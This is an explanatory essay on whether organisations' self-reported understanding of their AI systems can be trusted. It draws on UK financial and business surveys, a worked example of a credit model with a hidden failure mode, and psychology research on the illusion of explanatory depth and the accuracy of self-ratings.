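# How reliable are organisations' self-reports of understanding their AI systems?

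## What surveys ask organisations about their AI, and what understanding means

Banks, hospitals, employers and government departments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to assess loans, flag fraud, sort documents and answer customers. Regulators and ministries want to know how well these organisations understand their AI systems, and mostly they find out by sending a questionnaire or telephoning. Someone at the organisation answers, and the totals appear in a public report. Such an answer is a self-report, which is a statement an organisation makes about itself in a survey, a filing or an interview.

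Self-reports are easy to collect, and for plain facts they are often good enough. A bank can count its AI systems, but it is much less clear whether it can rate its own understanding of them. People can sincerely believe they understand a device and then fail to explain it, and a firm writing to its regulator has reasons to sound competent. Policymakers still use the answers as evidence, so it matters how closely those answers match what an organisation can predict, explain and repair.

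### Two surveys of British finance

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks answering for their UK operations. The regulators asked each firm how it would describe its understanding of the AI technologies in its operations, whether developed in-house or bought from outside. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported "partial understanding" and 34% "complete understanding". The regulators do not say how the remaining 20% answered. About 85% of the 118 firms, or roughly 100, used AI or planned to, so each percentage point represents about one firm.

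The survey did not test firms' answers, so a firm could claim complete understanding without explaining a decision, predicting an output or producing a record of a fault it had traced. The published results also do not show what a firm had to know to call its understanding complete.

The question also asked each firm for a single answer covering all its uses of AI. The median firm had nine uses, but the median among the largest UK banks was 39, and among the largest international banks 49. A bank of that size had to give the same answer for a fraud model that its own analysts had built and a chatbot that it rented. The regulators attributed the lack of complete understanding largely to third-party systems, which an outside supplier builds or runs. These made up a third of all uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022, and about two-thirds of the uses in human resources and in risk and compliance.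 So "partial understanding" might describe a firm that knows its own models thoroughly and its suppliers' models hardly at all, or one that half understands everything, though a supervisor would want to treat those two firms quite differently.

The 34% figure is not obviously too high, because much of the AI in question was older and simpler than a chatbot. Gradient boosting, a statistical technique that banks have used for years, accounted for 32% of uses, and transformer-based models, the family that includes large language models, for only 10%. Still, about 79% of firms named "appropriate transparency and explainability" as a small, medium or large constraint on adopting AI. If that percentage refers to all 118 firms, only about 25 did not name it, and since about 34 claimed complete understanding, at least nine or so must have done both. The two answers are not necessarily contradictory.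 A careful firm may fully understand the simple models it runs and avoid opaque ones because they are opaque, but an overconfident firm would have given the same answers.

People who cite these figures tend to leave out such caveats. *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, an article by the financial-technology news service Finextra, presented the answers as a finding about understanding itself. Officials also rely on the survey series. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, written for a committee of MPs, described the survey as a source of "crucial ongoing insight" into how regulated firms use AI.

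The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in the series. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the publication date as 26 October and the sample as 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. This time the published answers separate in-house systems from bought ones. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their in-house systems, and 24% claimed it of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contractual arrangements and vendor assurance, meaning the supplier's statements about its product. The 24% and 81% total more than 100%, so if they refer to the same respondents, some firms must have reported both deep knowledge and reliance on the vendor.

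Splitting the answer this way is an improvement because it shows which systems firms say they understand least. Firms also rate each system's "materiality", roughly how much it could affect their business and finances. Wraight reports that third-party systems made up 53% of those rated high-materiality, up from 35% in 2024. The systems that firms say they understand least are therefore a growing share of the AI that matters most to them. More than half of respondents (54%) also had difficulty applying their usual model checks to models supplied by vendors.

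The claim to know in-house systems deeply also needs checking. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms answering the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and around half periodic reviews of their systems. If the same firms answered both questions, at least a quarter claimed deep knowledge of their systems without reporting ongoing monitoring. Some of those firms may have other ways of learning how their models behave, but monitoring is the obvious one, and firms without it will tend to hear about failures late, from customers.

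### Why the two editions do not make a trend

Comparing the 34% "complete understanding" in 2024 with later figures does not show whether British finance now understands its AI better or worse. The 77% "deep knowledge" in 2026 would suggest a large improvement, while the 24% for third-party systems would suggest a decline.

"Complete" and "deep" mean different things, because a person can know a subject deeply while recognising that their knowledge is incomplete. In 2024 each firm gave one answer for all its AI, whereas the 2026 figures cover in-house and third-party systems separately. The respondents also changed, from 118 firms to 196, and barely half of the 196 finished the long questionnaire. According to DIGIT, the regulators cautioned that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparison with earlier years. Their caution was about the share of firms using AI, which is simpler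 to measure than understanding.

The technology also changed between the surveys. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt to their own needs, accounted for 17% of uses in the 2024 survey. Generative AI, an overlapping but not identical category, accounted for 56% of reported systems in 2026. Even a bank whose staff, models and knowledge had not changed could have answered "partial understanding" in 2024, because of its suppliers, and "deep knowledge" of its in-house systems in 2026.

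### What the government asks other businesses

Outside finance, a much larger survey is *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Interviewers telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. About 16% of businesses used AI. Interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology, then asked whether that person had a good knowledge of the technology the business used, so the results include only people who said they did.

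Researchers then held longer conversations with 100 of the businesses and asked them directly about five kinds of AI, which served as a rough check on their understanding. Organisations that already used AI were often unsure which technologies their tools used. Very few participants could explain how agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision) works. In the telephone survey, 13% of the 59 businesses that used agentic AI did not know whether they had developed it, bought it or paid someone else to develop it.

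These interviews are limited evidence. The screening question was about technology in general, so a person could pass it honestly while knowing little about AI. Most of the businesses did not use AI and could not be expected to explain it. A shopkeeper may also use a chatbot very well without recognising the phrase "natural language processing". Still, the interviews show that a general claim to know one's technology is little guarantee of specific knowledge about AI.

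The answers about human checking of AI output follow a similar pattern. On the telephone, 67% of AI-using businesses reported "significant input or checking". In the longer interviews, most businesses said that someone always reviewed the output, but this was usually the person who had used the tool, and only a few businesses had a set procedure. DSIT warns that its figures on the effects of AI "may not provide a completely accurate picture" because they are self-reported. The same warning applies to anything a business reports about its own understanding. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covered the same topics again, with 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April 2026 and 50 longer ones.

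In an older government-backed survey, employers rated their businesses' knowledge of AI on a scale. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Douglas and Radukic, 2026) reports interviews that the polling company Ipsos held with 801 employers between March and June 2024. The interviewers asked, "How would you describe the level of knowledge of AI in your business overall?" Of the 373 employers that used AI or planned to, 43% answered intermediate or above and 56% beginner or novice.

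Finance and insurance came last of the sectors listed, with 24% at intermediate or above. In the same year, a third of the regulators' respondents, in the same industry, called their understanding complete. Several differences between the surveys could explain the gap. Only 55 finance and insurance employers answered, a number that Fenton and colleagues flag as small. Their sample was meant to represent employers generally, including small ones, while banks with specialist staff dominated the regulators' sample. "Knowledge of AI" is also a wider subject than "the AI technologies implemented in our operations", so a firm might understand its one fraud model completely and still feel like a novice about AI. Whatever the reason, a reader who saw only one of the surveys would get the wrong idea of how confident the industry is.

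### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Part of the trouble is that "understanding" covers several abilities. A person who understands a system may be able to describe its normal behaviour, predict its behaviour in new cases, anticipate how it will fail, or explain the causes of its behaviour well enough to repair it. A hypothetical bank with one credit-scoring model could have some of these abilities and lack others.

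The bank offers personal loans and uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default within a year. The bank lends whenever that probability is below 6%. The model takes in 40 facts about the applicant, including income, missed payments, the share of credit-card limits in use and the age of the oldest account. It uses gradient boosting, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, fitting each new tree to correct the errors of the trees before it.

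**Describing normal behaviour.** The bank's risk manager can list the model's inputs and outputs, and knows how it performs on average. The model approves about 70% of applicants. It predicts that 3.0% of those approved will default, and 3.1% do. The manager can also rank the 40 inputs by their overall influence, which is called feature importance. Firms are well equipped to learn these things. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of firms using AI tracked accuracy or similar measures, and 72% used feature importance.

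**Predicting new cases.** A colleague hands the manager the file of an applicant the model has not yet scored. The applicant earns £31,000, has missed no payments, uses 65% of their card limit and opened a first account 14 months ago. Before anyone runs the model, the manager predicts whether it will approve or refuse the applicant and writes down the answer with a rough probability. Then the colleague changes one fact, cutting card use to 20%, and the manager predicts again. Researchers call this forward simulation.

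A ranking of inputs is of limited help because, in a model made of trees, the effect of one input depends on the others. Paying down a credit card might cut the predicted risk sharply for someone with a ten-year record but hardly at all for someone with a 14-month one. The model approves 70% of applicants, so a manager who writes "approve" every time will be right in about 70% of cases without understanding anything, and only a score clearly above that is evidence of skill.

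**Anticipating failures.** A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. The imaginary bank's system has one that affects applicants who have recently moved to Britain. The credit agency has no payment history for them and returns a blank, which the bank's software turns into a zero. The model then scores them as if they had a perfect payment record. It predicts a default rate of 3% for these newcomers, but the actual rate is 9%.

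This failure barely changes the averages. If newcomers make up 2% of approved applicants, and the predictions for everyone else are right, the overall default rate is 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 9%, or 3.12%. The risk manager sees 3.1% where the model predicted 3.0% and has no cause for alarm. The manager might even predict perfectly that the model will approve newcomers, yet not suspect that these decisions are bad. To anticipate the failure, someone has to ask which people the training data lacked and what happens to missing entries, and then check that group separately.

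**Explaining causes well enough to repair them.** Once the losses appear, two analysts disagree about the cause. One blames the blanks. The other has noticed that the newcomers earn high salaries, and thinks the model gives income too much weight. Both explanations fit the losses, so the analysts test them by replacing the newcomers' zeros with the average number of missed payments among other applicants, changing nothing else, and running the model again. The predicted risk should climb if the zeros are to blame and hardly move if income is. If it climbs, the bank can record blanks as "unknown", retrain the model and confirm that the newcomers' predictions approach 9% while other people's don't change. The bank could instead send all newcomers to a human underwriter. That would limit the losses, and might be the right thing to do on the first day, but it would not remove the cause.

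Tools for explaining models help with only some of this. In the 2024 survey, 81% of AI-using firms used at least one such tool, and 64% used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by considering them in every combination. Suppose the model predicts 5% for an applicant about whom it has no information, 3% given only the missed-payments entry, 6% given only card use, and 3% given both. If the missed-payments entry comes first, it lowers the prediction by 2 points and card use then adds nothing. If card use comes first, it adds 1 point and the missed-payments entry then takes off 3. Averaging over the two orders gives −2.5 points for missed payments and +0.5 for card use, which sum to the 2-point drop from 5% to 3%.

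For a newcomer at the imaginary bank, that arithmetic correctly traces the low score to the missed-payments entry. This helps an analyst see which column to check, but it doesn't show that the zero stands for a blank. So the fact that four in five firms use explanation tools is good evidence that they can produce explanations but weak evidence that they can find and fix a fault.

Behavioural understanding is the ability to predict what a system will do, including how it will handle new inputs and where it will fail. Mechanistic understanding is the ability to say what inside the system produces its behaviour and what change would alter it. A person can have one without the other. An engineer may know every line of the software that prepares the data and still be poor at guessing individual scores, while a loan officer who has watched the model for five years may guess them very well without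 knowing what produces them. If a regulator asked, either could honestly report a good understanding of the model.

### Reliability, validity and the missing test

Survey researchers judge a measure by its reliability and validity, which people often confuse. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

Suppose the imaginary bank answers "complete understanding" in both March and April. On this limited evidence, the answer is reliable, but it's wrong if nobody at the bank knows about the blanks. Repeating the question won't reveal the mistake, because a bank that is consistently mistaken gives the same answer as one that does understand its system.

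Judging the validity of a self-report requires a criterion measure, which is an independent test or observation to check it against. For prediction, the criterion could be a forward simulation with 100 applications the bank had set aside. For failures, the bank could list the weaknesses it expects, and an outsider could compare the list with the following year's errors. For repair, a tester could plant a fault in a copy of the system and see whether the staff find it. If firms that answer "complete" do better on one of these tests than firms that answer "partial", the answer has some validity for the ability it measures. The same answer might have high validity for describing normal behaviour and none for repair.

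Poor reliability limits validity. Statisticians express the agreement between two rounds of answers as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If two rounds correlate at 0.5, then on the standard theory of measurement error, the answers' correlation with even a flawless test cannot exceed the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. Reliability is a particular problem for organisations because a different person may fill in the form each time. In the 2024 survey, most firms named three or more people or bodies as accountable for AI. Some 72% named executive leadership, 64% developers and data scientists, and 57% the business areas that used the systems. A data scientist and a chief operating officer at the same bank might well give different answers, even on the same day.

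The British surveys include no independent measure of understanding against which to check organisations' answers. DSIT refined its questionnaire through a pilot and cognitive testing, in which researchers check how people interpret the questions. This makes respondents more likely to interpret a question the same way, but it cannot show that their answers are true.

Fenton and colleagues provide the closest thing to evidence that these self-ratings are valid. Among employers that rated their AI knowledge as intermediate or above, 21% had developed AI models for internal use in the previous three years, compared with 3% of self-described beginners and novices. The ratings therefore seem to carry some information, since building a model is more concrete than feeling knowledgeable. But the same person supplied both answers, and a boastful respondent could inflate both. An organisation can also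 build a model without being able to predict its failures, as in the example of the imaginary bank.

In the same project, about 61% of employers rated their staff as good at keeping information safe when using AI, while 19% of full-time workers in a separate survey of the public felt confident in that skill. Fenton and colleagues rightly treat the gap as indicative only, because the samples differed and the workers were answering about their day-to-day lives. Workers' modesty could also explain part of it. Even so, a 42-point gap is a reason to ask who in an organisation is doing the rating.

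### Who needs which kind of understanding

The kind of understanding an organisation needs of an AI system depends on what the organisation controls and what it would have to do if something went wrong. No organisation needs every kind of understanding of every system, so a low self-rating is sometimes acceptable.

A bank needs to describe, predict and anticipate how a lending model behaves on its own applicants, even if it bought the model, because nobody else sees those applicants. It also needs to explain and repair whatever it controls itself, such as the data it feeds in, the cut-off for approval and the fallback when the model is down. It doesn't need to know the supplier's internal design in detail, as long as it can test the product's behaviour and get faults corrected.

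Vendor assurance is a poor substitute for that testing. Suppose the imaginary bank had bought its model. The vendor might have designed it to handle blanks properly and truthfully said so in the documentation. The bank's software would still have turned the blanks into zeros before they reached the model, and no statement from the vendor could have covered a fault the vendor never saw. A contract may settle who pays for the losses, but a loan officer can't learn from it which applicants the model gets wrong. Staff can also come to mistake the vendor's knowledge for their own. Wraight notes that regulated firms remain legally responsible for their own due diligence, risk management and contingency planning when they buy from others, even where regulators now oversee the largest technology suppliers directly.

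Only 24% of firms claim deep knowledge of third-party systems. How worrying this is depends on what respondents took "deep knowledge" to mean, which we can't tell from the percentage alone. If they took it to mean knowing how the supplier's model works inside, 24% is unsurprising and perhaps even high. If they took it to mean knowing how the product behaves on their own customers, about three-quarters of firms lack knowledge that they cannot delegate.

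A vendor that sells a scoring model to many lenders needs to anticipate failures across all of them, including lenders whose customers are very different from the people in the training data. It has to know the conditions under which its product stops working, so that it can tell the lenders, and to predict what a new version will change before they find out. It also needs to be able to repair its product, but a vendor that builds on another company's foundation model can repair only the parts it controls, such as settings, instructions and any additional training. Its assurance to customers then depends on the other company's assurance. Many vendors may well depend on the same handful of companies, since three suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model providers that firms named in 2024.

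The developer that trains a model has the greatest need for mechanistic understanding, because only the developer can change the model's internals, and every vendor and bank downstream inherits the faults it leaves. Expecting this understanding is reasonable for a credit-scoring model with 40 inputs, because an engineer can print out the trees and follow an applicant through them. A large language model contains billions of numerical settings, and its developer can often retrain it until a fault stops appearing without being able to say what inside the model caused it. The developer then can't be sure whether retraining removed the cause or only stopped the tests from detecting it.

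## Why people overrate how well they can explain things

A manager who tells a regulator that the bank completely understands its lending model may be sincere but wrong. People judge their understanding largely by feeling, and psychologists have found that people often feel they understand more than they can explain.

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University named it in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), which reports twelve studies. Most later researchers have used Rozenblit and Keil's procedure or a shortened version of it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues have looked for the same illusion in people reading explanations of an AI system's predictions.

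### Rate, explain, rate again

Participants first learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* says they were trained with sample explanations of a crossbow that deserved a 1, a 4 and a 7. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes a 7 as a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 as little more than a vague image.

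Participants then rated how well they understood 48 things, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, including can openers and zippers. Next they wrote explanations of four of them, setting out the chain of causes from the first step to the last. A participant explaining a zipper might write that the slider pushes two rows of teeth together, but get stuck on why the teeth stay together when someone pulls on the jacket.

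After writing each explanation, participants rated their understanding again. They then answered a diagnostic question that experts consider central to understanding the device, and gave another rating. Finally, they read a short, thorough explanation by an expert and rated themselves one last time. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski describes these steps in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009), and notes that in the later ratings participants were supposed to judge what they had known at the start, excluding anything they learned from the expert. Ratings dropped strongly at each step, and participants were often shocked at how little they had known.

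Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge, such as national capitals, film plots and how to cook pasta. Wilson reports that ratings for these fell little or not at all. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that they had found something more specific than general overconfidence, which should have led people to overrate their geography too.

The drop is usually modest. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, ran a shorter version on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Fifty participants rated their understanding of five devices and explained them, and 49 did the same for mental disorders, for example how the symptoms of depression develop. The average rating across the two groups fell from 3.59 to 3.03. These participants overrated their understanding even though they had first placed it near the middle of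 the scale.

In a second experiment, Zeveney and Marsh asked 50 people to explain eight mental disorders and another 50 to list as many characteristics of each as they could. The explainers' average self-rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31, while the listers' barely changed, from 2.97 to 3.02. Much of what organisations write down about their AI models is also a list. The risk manager at the imaginary bank, who could list and rank the lending model's inputs, was doing the same task as the listers and could have done so for years without losing confidence.

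The basic effect has held up well. Humiston (2023), in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, found the same drop for political policies in a much larger sample than earlier researchers used.

### Where the illusion comes from, and which causes apply to AI

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes, and later researchers have added more. Some of them apply to AI much better than others.

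One cause is that people mistake what they can see for what they remember. With a bicycle in front of them, they can work out how the pedals drive the wheel, and they underestimate how much they rely on looking at it. An AI model has no visible moving parts, so this cause hardly applies directly, but a dashboard can have a similar effect. If the risk manager looks at a chart of the most influential inputs every week, the model may come to seem familiar. Unlike a bicycle, though, the chart doesn't reveal the workings to someone who looks closely, and the manager could never learn from it that the bank's software had turned blanks into zeros.

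People also confuse levels of explanation. In Ylikoski's example, someone learns what a car's brakes do, then learns that brakes have lines and pads, and feels that they now understand brakes, although they haven't learned how those parts work. Knowing the names of the parts makes this mistake easier, especially with AI, because the field has many impressive terms. A bank director can learn in an afternoon that a chatbot runs on a transformer, that transformers use attention, and that the model produces text piece by piece. These facts are true, but they won't help the director work out why the chatbot quoted a customer the wrong interest rate.

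People also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Since everyday English uses the same words for both, people may answer the easier question without noticing. An organisation whose staff use an AI tool skilfully every day could easily make the same mistake when a regulator asks how well it understands the tool.

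Another cause is that explanations have no obvious end. Someone asked for the capital of Peru knows whether they have the answer, but someone asked how a zipper works can't tell in advance how much there is to say, so it is hard to check in their head whether they could say it. The problem is worse with AI. Rozenblit and Keil finished their experiment by giving participants an expert's explanation. An expert could write one for the imaginary bank's lending model, but nobody could write one for a large language model.

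The last of Rozenblit and Keil's four causes is lack of practice. People rarely have to explain how zippers work, so they have few past failures to learn from. How far this applies to AI depends on the person's job. A model validator, who tests models and defends the findings before a committee, has probably failed to explain something fairly recently, while an executive who only reads the committee's minutes may never have tried.

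Wilson describes a newer and popular theory, the community-of-knowledge hypothesis, according to which people fail to separate what they know from what others know. Wilson cites an experiment by Sloman and Rabb in which people claimed to understand phenomena better after reading that scientists understood them and that the explanation was easy to access. The phenomena were made up, so the participants could not have known anything about them.

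Zeveney and Marsh's results fit this theory only loosely. Their participants thought that society understood devices better than mental disorders, and the illusion was larger for devices. People who thought society understood a subject well also tended to rate their own understanding higher (correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4). But the correlations were no weaker after people had tried to explain, when the illusion should have shrunk. Writing the explanations may also have affected participants' opinions of society's knowledge, which they gave only afterwards.

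If the theory is right, it applies most obviously to AI that an organisation buys. The supplier employs people who understand the product, the contract entitles the organisation to ask them questions, and its staff may come to feel that they understand the product too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may also feel they know whatever they could find out from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one. But large language models are well known for being hard to understand, so staff may gain less confidence from the supplier's expertise. The theory predicts that they would overrate their understanding more with an older, better-understood kind of model.

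People may also overrate their understanding of things they feel they ought to know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Gaviria and Corredor in which people overestimated their knowledge of inflation more than their knowledge of the stock market, apparently because they thought knowing about inflation was more desirable. Rozenblit and Keil doubted that desirability mattered. If it does, a bank should be especially prone to overrating its knowledge of its own AI, because admitting ignorance of it to a regulator would be very embarrassing.

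### What the drop in ratings measures

Meyers and colleagues gave good reasons not to conclude that someone whose rating drops from 6 to 4 had overrated their understanding by two points.

The usual interpretation is that trying to explain a zipper lowers people's ratings of their own understanding because it exposes gaps in their knowledge of zippers. If so, it should not change how well they think they understand snow. Meyers and colleagues tested this by having people rate their understanding of six things, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. The first two experiments used only devices. The third used two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions (immigration and trade with China). In the second and third experiments, a comparison group typed out a dull description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

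| Average rating, before → after | The thing explained | The five things not explained | Comparison group, all six things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (240 explained) | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | none |
| Experiment 2 (156 explained, 172 copied) | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| Experiment 3 (119 explained, 145 copied) | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

People lowered their ratings for things they had not tried to explain. They even lowered them, though by less, after copying out a paragraph about a bedroom.

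In the second experiment, people's ratings of how well they understood the device they explained fell by 0.36. The comparison group's ratings fell by 0.19, so about half of the drop would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because people who hear the same question twice suspect that their first answer was too generous. The remaining 0.17 is the effect of explaining. But ratings of the other devices fell by 0.44, which is 0.25 more than in the comparison group. A general loss of confidence could therefore account for the whole 0.17, even if nobody discovered a particular gap in their knowledge of the device they explained. Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that explaining one thing lowers ratings of other things more than ratings of the thing explained, because the pattern varied from item to item. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers rated their understanding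 of speedometers slightly higher afterwards, and their understanding of everything else lower.

In these experiments, more people finished the copying task than the explaining task, so some of those asked to explain may have given up, leaving a more reflective group. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effects were smaller in the third experiment, where the imbalance was greater. Wilson objects that participants gave all six second ratings on one page, which invited them to compare the items, and that the instructions differed from Rozenblit and Keil's. Yet when Wilson had people explain six of twelve devices, their ratings fell even more for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones.

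To account for this, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024), a University of Waterloo thesis supervised by two of Meyers's co-authors, proposes that a failed explanation has two effects. It makes people notice gaps in their knowledge of the thing they tried to explain, and it makes them feel temporarily less knowledgeable about most other things. The evidence that the first effect is separate comes from the quality of the explanations, which the thesis scored with ChatGPT. People whose explanations fell furthest short of their first ratings also lowered their ratings most for the thing they had explained, but the drop in their ratings for everything else was unrelated to how badly they had explained it.

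The thesis also complicates the contrast between kinds of knowledge. It confirmed that people don't overrate their knowledge of common procedures, but it found the illusion for familiar film plots, where Rozenblit and Keil had found little or none. When the list of things to rate included some procedures, the illusion disappeared, for reasons that remain unclear. Because the effect depends on what else is on the list, it is a poor basis for correcting anyone's score.

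Wilson also raises the possibility of regression to the mean. Some very high ratings are partly due to chance, so people who give them will tend to give lower ones next time, whether or not they have learned anything. This can't explain why a whole group's average falls, because people who began with unusually low ratings should give higher ones, offsetting the drop. But if a regulator went back only to the firms that had answered "complete understanding", some would probably give a lower answer simply because the regulator had picked out the highest ones.

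Most importantly, the drop is the difference between two self-ratings. A risk manager who lowers their rating from 6 to 4 after failing to explain the lending model has become more modest, but a test might show that they deserve a 2. Checking the new rating requires a separate measure of understanding, such as how well the manager predicts the model's decisions.

It isn't clear how long the modesty lasts, or what good it does. Meyers and colleagues suspect that it fades quickly, whereas Wilson found that some of it remained a week later, even for devices that participants had not seen before. In earlier work from the Meyers group, people who had failed to explain something became more willing to follow economists' opinions over the general public's. But Humiston found that people who had tried to explain a policy were less moved by a persuasive argument about it. Making managers explain their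 organisation's AI therefore won't necessarily make them listen more readily to its engineers.

### Whether expertise protects

The illusion also affects people with expertise, so a bank may not avoid it by giving the regulator's questionnaire to a specialist. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil found that people with more education judged quite accurately how well they could explain topics that were merely familiar, but overrated how well they could explain topics from their own college major. In a third experiment, Fisher and Keil traced this to participants not realising how much detail they had forgotten.

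The "experts" in these experiments had studied a subject at college, which is different from working with a system every day. A validator who took the lending model apart last month has had little time to forget how it works. The finding is more worrying for a former modeller who now runs a department, remembers understanding such models thoroughly, and hasn't looked inside one for ten years. Some of the executives whom firms name as accountable for their AI must fit that description. The bank may also have retrained or replaced the model since they last examined it, in which case even a perfect memory of it would be out of date.

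Ylikoski argues that working scientists have the same problem. He treats understanding something as the ability to work out what would happen if conditions were different. People can demonstrate this ability by controlling or repairing the thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it to others. A regulator would want a bank to have much the same abilities. The *sense* of understanding is the feeling of having grasped something, and people can have either the feeling or the ability without the other.

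The feeling is still useful as a signal that people know enough for their purpose and can stop looking for more information. Understanding almost anything completely would take more time than it is worth. The imaginary bank's risk manager saw that defaults were close to the model's prediction, felt satisfied, and moved on to other work. That was sensible for running the loan book that week, but it would be a mistake to report the same satisfaction to a regulator as knowledge of how the model fails.

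Ylikoski gives several reasons why scientists might overrate how well they can explain things. They use the same minds as everyone else. Journals give them detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. At the edge of what is known, they have no correct expert account to compare with their own. And because science depends on a division of labour, they must constantly judge how well people in other fields understand things. They aren't competent to test this themselves, so they rely on reputation. Ylikoski offers these reasons as hypotheses and does not test them, but the last two also describe a bank's position well. A chief risk officer judging what the data science team or a supplier understands has to rely on much the same indirect signs.

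Others are more optimistic. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, calls laypeople's explanations "remarkably coarse" and accepts that scientists may not be so different. But he points out that science works anyway, because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and that scientists who treat their explanations as provisional can be well aware of it. To uncover illusions, Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their plans and predictions before they see the data.

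Heck's point also affects how to read the British figures. If nobody understands anything completely, then every firm that claimed "complete understanding" was literally wrong, and presumably meant "good enough". A firm that answered "partial understanding" might know just as much about its models and be more aware of what it doesn't know. Ranking firms by their answers could then put the more careful ones at the bottom.

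### What carries over to an organisation's answer

The participants in this research were individuals, mostly students or people recruited online. They judged how well they understood objects such as zippers and speedometers, with little at stake. None of them answered on behalf of a bank, could consult its records, or had to consider how a regulator would react.

The finding that applies best here is that an unprompted first rating is weak evidence of understanding. The 2024 survey collected only a first rating, which Rozenblit and Keil found to be the highest in their procedure. The wording of the question may affect ratings as much as having to explain does. In their second experiment, Meyers and colleagues used the same six devices as in the first but added an instruction that understanding meant being able to state precisely how each step causes the next. The average first rating was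 about half a point lower. That difference is roughly as large as the drop that explaining produced in the first experiment, but different people took part in the two experiments, so something other than the instruction may have caused it.

The illusion measured half a point on a seven-point scale, but there is no sound way to convert that into how many of the 34% of firms claiming complete understanding should have given a lower answer. The participants also differed from these firms, since they rated themselves about 3.5 out of 7 on zippers, while the firms chose the top answer available.

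A person who mistakes other people's knowledge for their own will rate their own understanding wrongly, but an organisation's understanding includes what its employees know between them. An executive who can't explain a bank's lending model may therefore be right to report that the bank can, provided that the validator who understands it still works there and someone would think to consult them. The executive would be wrong to count what only the supplier knows, or what a data scientist knew before leaving. To find out whether the bank still has the knowledge, the person completing the form needs to ask the validator rather than assume that someone there must know.

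## How closely self-ratings match test scores

Researchers check self-ratings by asking people to rate their own ability, testing them, and calculating the correlation between the ratings and the scores. They have done this for school subjects, sports, medical skills, foreign languages and jobs, and the average correlation has stayed close to 0.3 for more than forty years.

People who rate themselves higher tend to perform better, but only slightly. A regulator could still use self-ratings to help decide which firms to visit first. It could not use the correlation to work out how many firms understand their AI, because ratings can put people in the right order even if everyone rates themselves too high.

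### Four decades of averages

In 1982 the psychologists Mabe and West averaged 267 correlations between self-ratings and measured performance, taken from 55 studies, and got 0.29. The correlations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If they followed a bell curve, about one in eight was negative, meaning that people who rated themselves higher tended to do worse.

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, averaged the results of 22 meta-analyses, which are studies that statistically combine earlier ones. These covered more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014). The average correlation was again 0.29. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Mabe and West's review was one of the 22 and about ten of the others shared some participants. But all 22 averages were positive, and all but one lay between 0.09 and 0.39.

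Newer work has found similar results. Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with their results on standard tests. Across 115 samples and 36,833 people, the average correlation was 0.30. Patzl and colleagues then repeated the analysis in 4,980 ways, varying which results they included and how they combined them. The correlation was positive and statistically significant in 96% of these versions, and the average was 0.32. Some checks suggested that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, but adjusting for this made little difference. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis covering a range of tasks, also reports a correlation of 0.32.

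These researchers mostly studied abilities, whereas the British regulators asked about understanding. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010) came closer to the regulators' question by combining studies in which people rated their own knowledge during a course or workplace training. According to Armstrong and Fukami's commentary of the same title, the analysis covered 166 studies and 41,237 learners, three-quarters of them university students and about a fifth employees. On average, self-rated knowledge correlated at 0.34 with what people had learned and 0.59 with their motivation. It also correlated more strongly with their satisfaction with the course than with their learning.

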